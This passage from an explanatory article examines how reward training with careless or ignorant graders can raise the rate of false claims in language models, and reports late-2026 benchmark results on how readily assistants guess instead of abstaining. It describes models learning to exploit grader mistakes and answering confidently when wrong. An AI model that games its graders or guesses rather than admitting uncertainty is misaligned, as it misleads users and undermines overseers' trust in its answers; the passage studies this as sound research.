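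The same pressure eliminates the superstition if 90% of graders know it is false, so reward training amplifies the majority view among graders. Scattered grading mistakes do much less damage. If a grader accepts 3% of wrong answers on every subject, the confidence above which answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining falls only from 75% to 74%.

There is good evidence that flawed graders can increase false output. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that 61.9% of the claims in long answers by Alibaba's Qwen3-8B were incorrect. Training the model to score well with a general-purpose language-model judge raised this to 65.4%. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which such judges sometimes marked long, incorrect answers as correct, even in mathematics.

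Kang and colleagues showed how a grader's lack of knowledge can have this effect. They trained two reward models, both starting from Llama 2 7B, to predict how factual a response is. One learned from graded responses written by GPT-3.5, a more knowledgeable model. These contained many true claims that Llama couldn't verify, so the reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores. The other learned from graded responses written by Llama itself, in which unfamiliar claims were mostly false, so it learned to give them low scores. When the researchers used each reward model to train Llama to write biographies and plot summaries, the Llama trained with the second produced far fewer false claims and about as many true ones.

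These results concern careless or ignorant graders rather than graders who share a misconception. The evidence on misconceptions is more encouraging. Kalai and colleagues (2025) cite studies in which training on human or AI feedback reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Chat models also do better on TruthfulQA than base models of similar ability. We would expect this if graders are better informed than the average web writer or have time to look things up, even if they hold some misconceptions themselves.

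Using several graders only partly protects against grader errors. Wei and colleagues had three language models judge their trained model, and its rate of wrong answers was between 18.2% and 20.2%. This makes it unlikely that the model had learned to exploit one judge's quirks, but all three judges could share a mistake that is common on the web. None of these studies tested this directly by training models with graders that had a known false belief and checking whether the models adopted it.

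### Where assistants stood in late 2026

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis runs a test that penalizes guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which introduced the test, cites the argument about incentives by Kalai and colleagues. The questions cover business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers wrongly, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

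When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. In late 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% correct answers and a net score of 67, which implies about 12% wrong answers. With the same answers and a penalty of 9 points per error, it would score about −29, so it would still be too willing to answer when errors are heavily penalized.

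Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct. Claude Fable 5.2's rate, calculated from the published scores, is about 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon tied for the lowest rate at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. Kalai and colleagues explain in a summary of their work that a small model that has no knowledge of Māori can simply report that, while a model with some knowledge has to estimate how confident to be.

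The hallucination rate can also rise when a model is no worse overall. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5, but that its hallucination rate had risen from 63.6% to 72.6%. The newer model abstained less, but wrong answers rose only from about 22% to 24% of all questions, and the net scores were level.

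Such figures separate how much a model knows from how readily it answers. The wide gap between Claude's and Gemini's hallucination rates suggests that post-training choices affect how readily a model answers, since both companies start with models trained to predict text. But the figures don't show whether a wrong answer came from copying a myth, guessing at a missing fact or misusing a learned one. To separate these causes, researchers would need the base models and their training text, as well as the assistants' answers.
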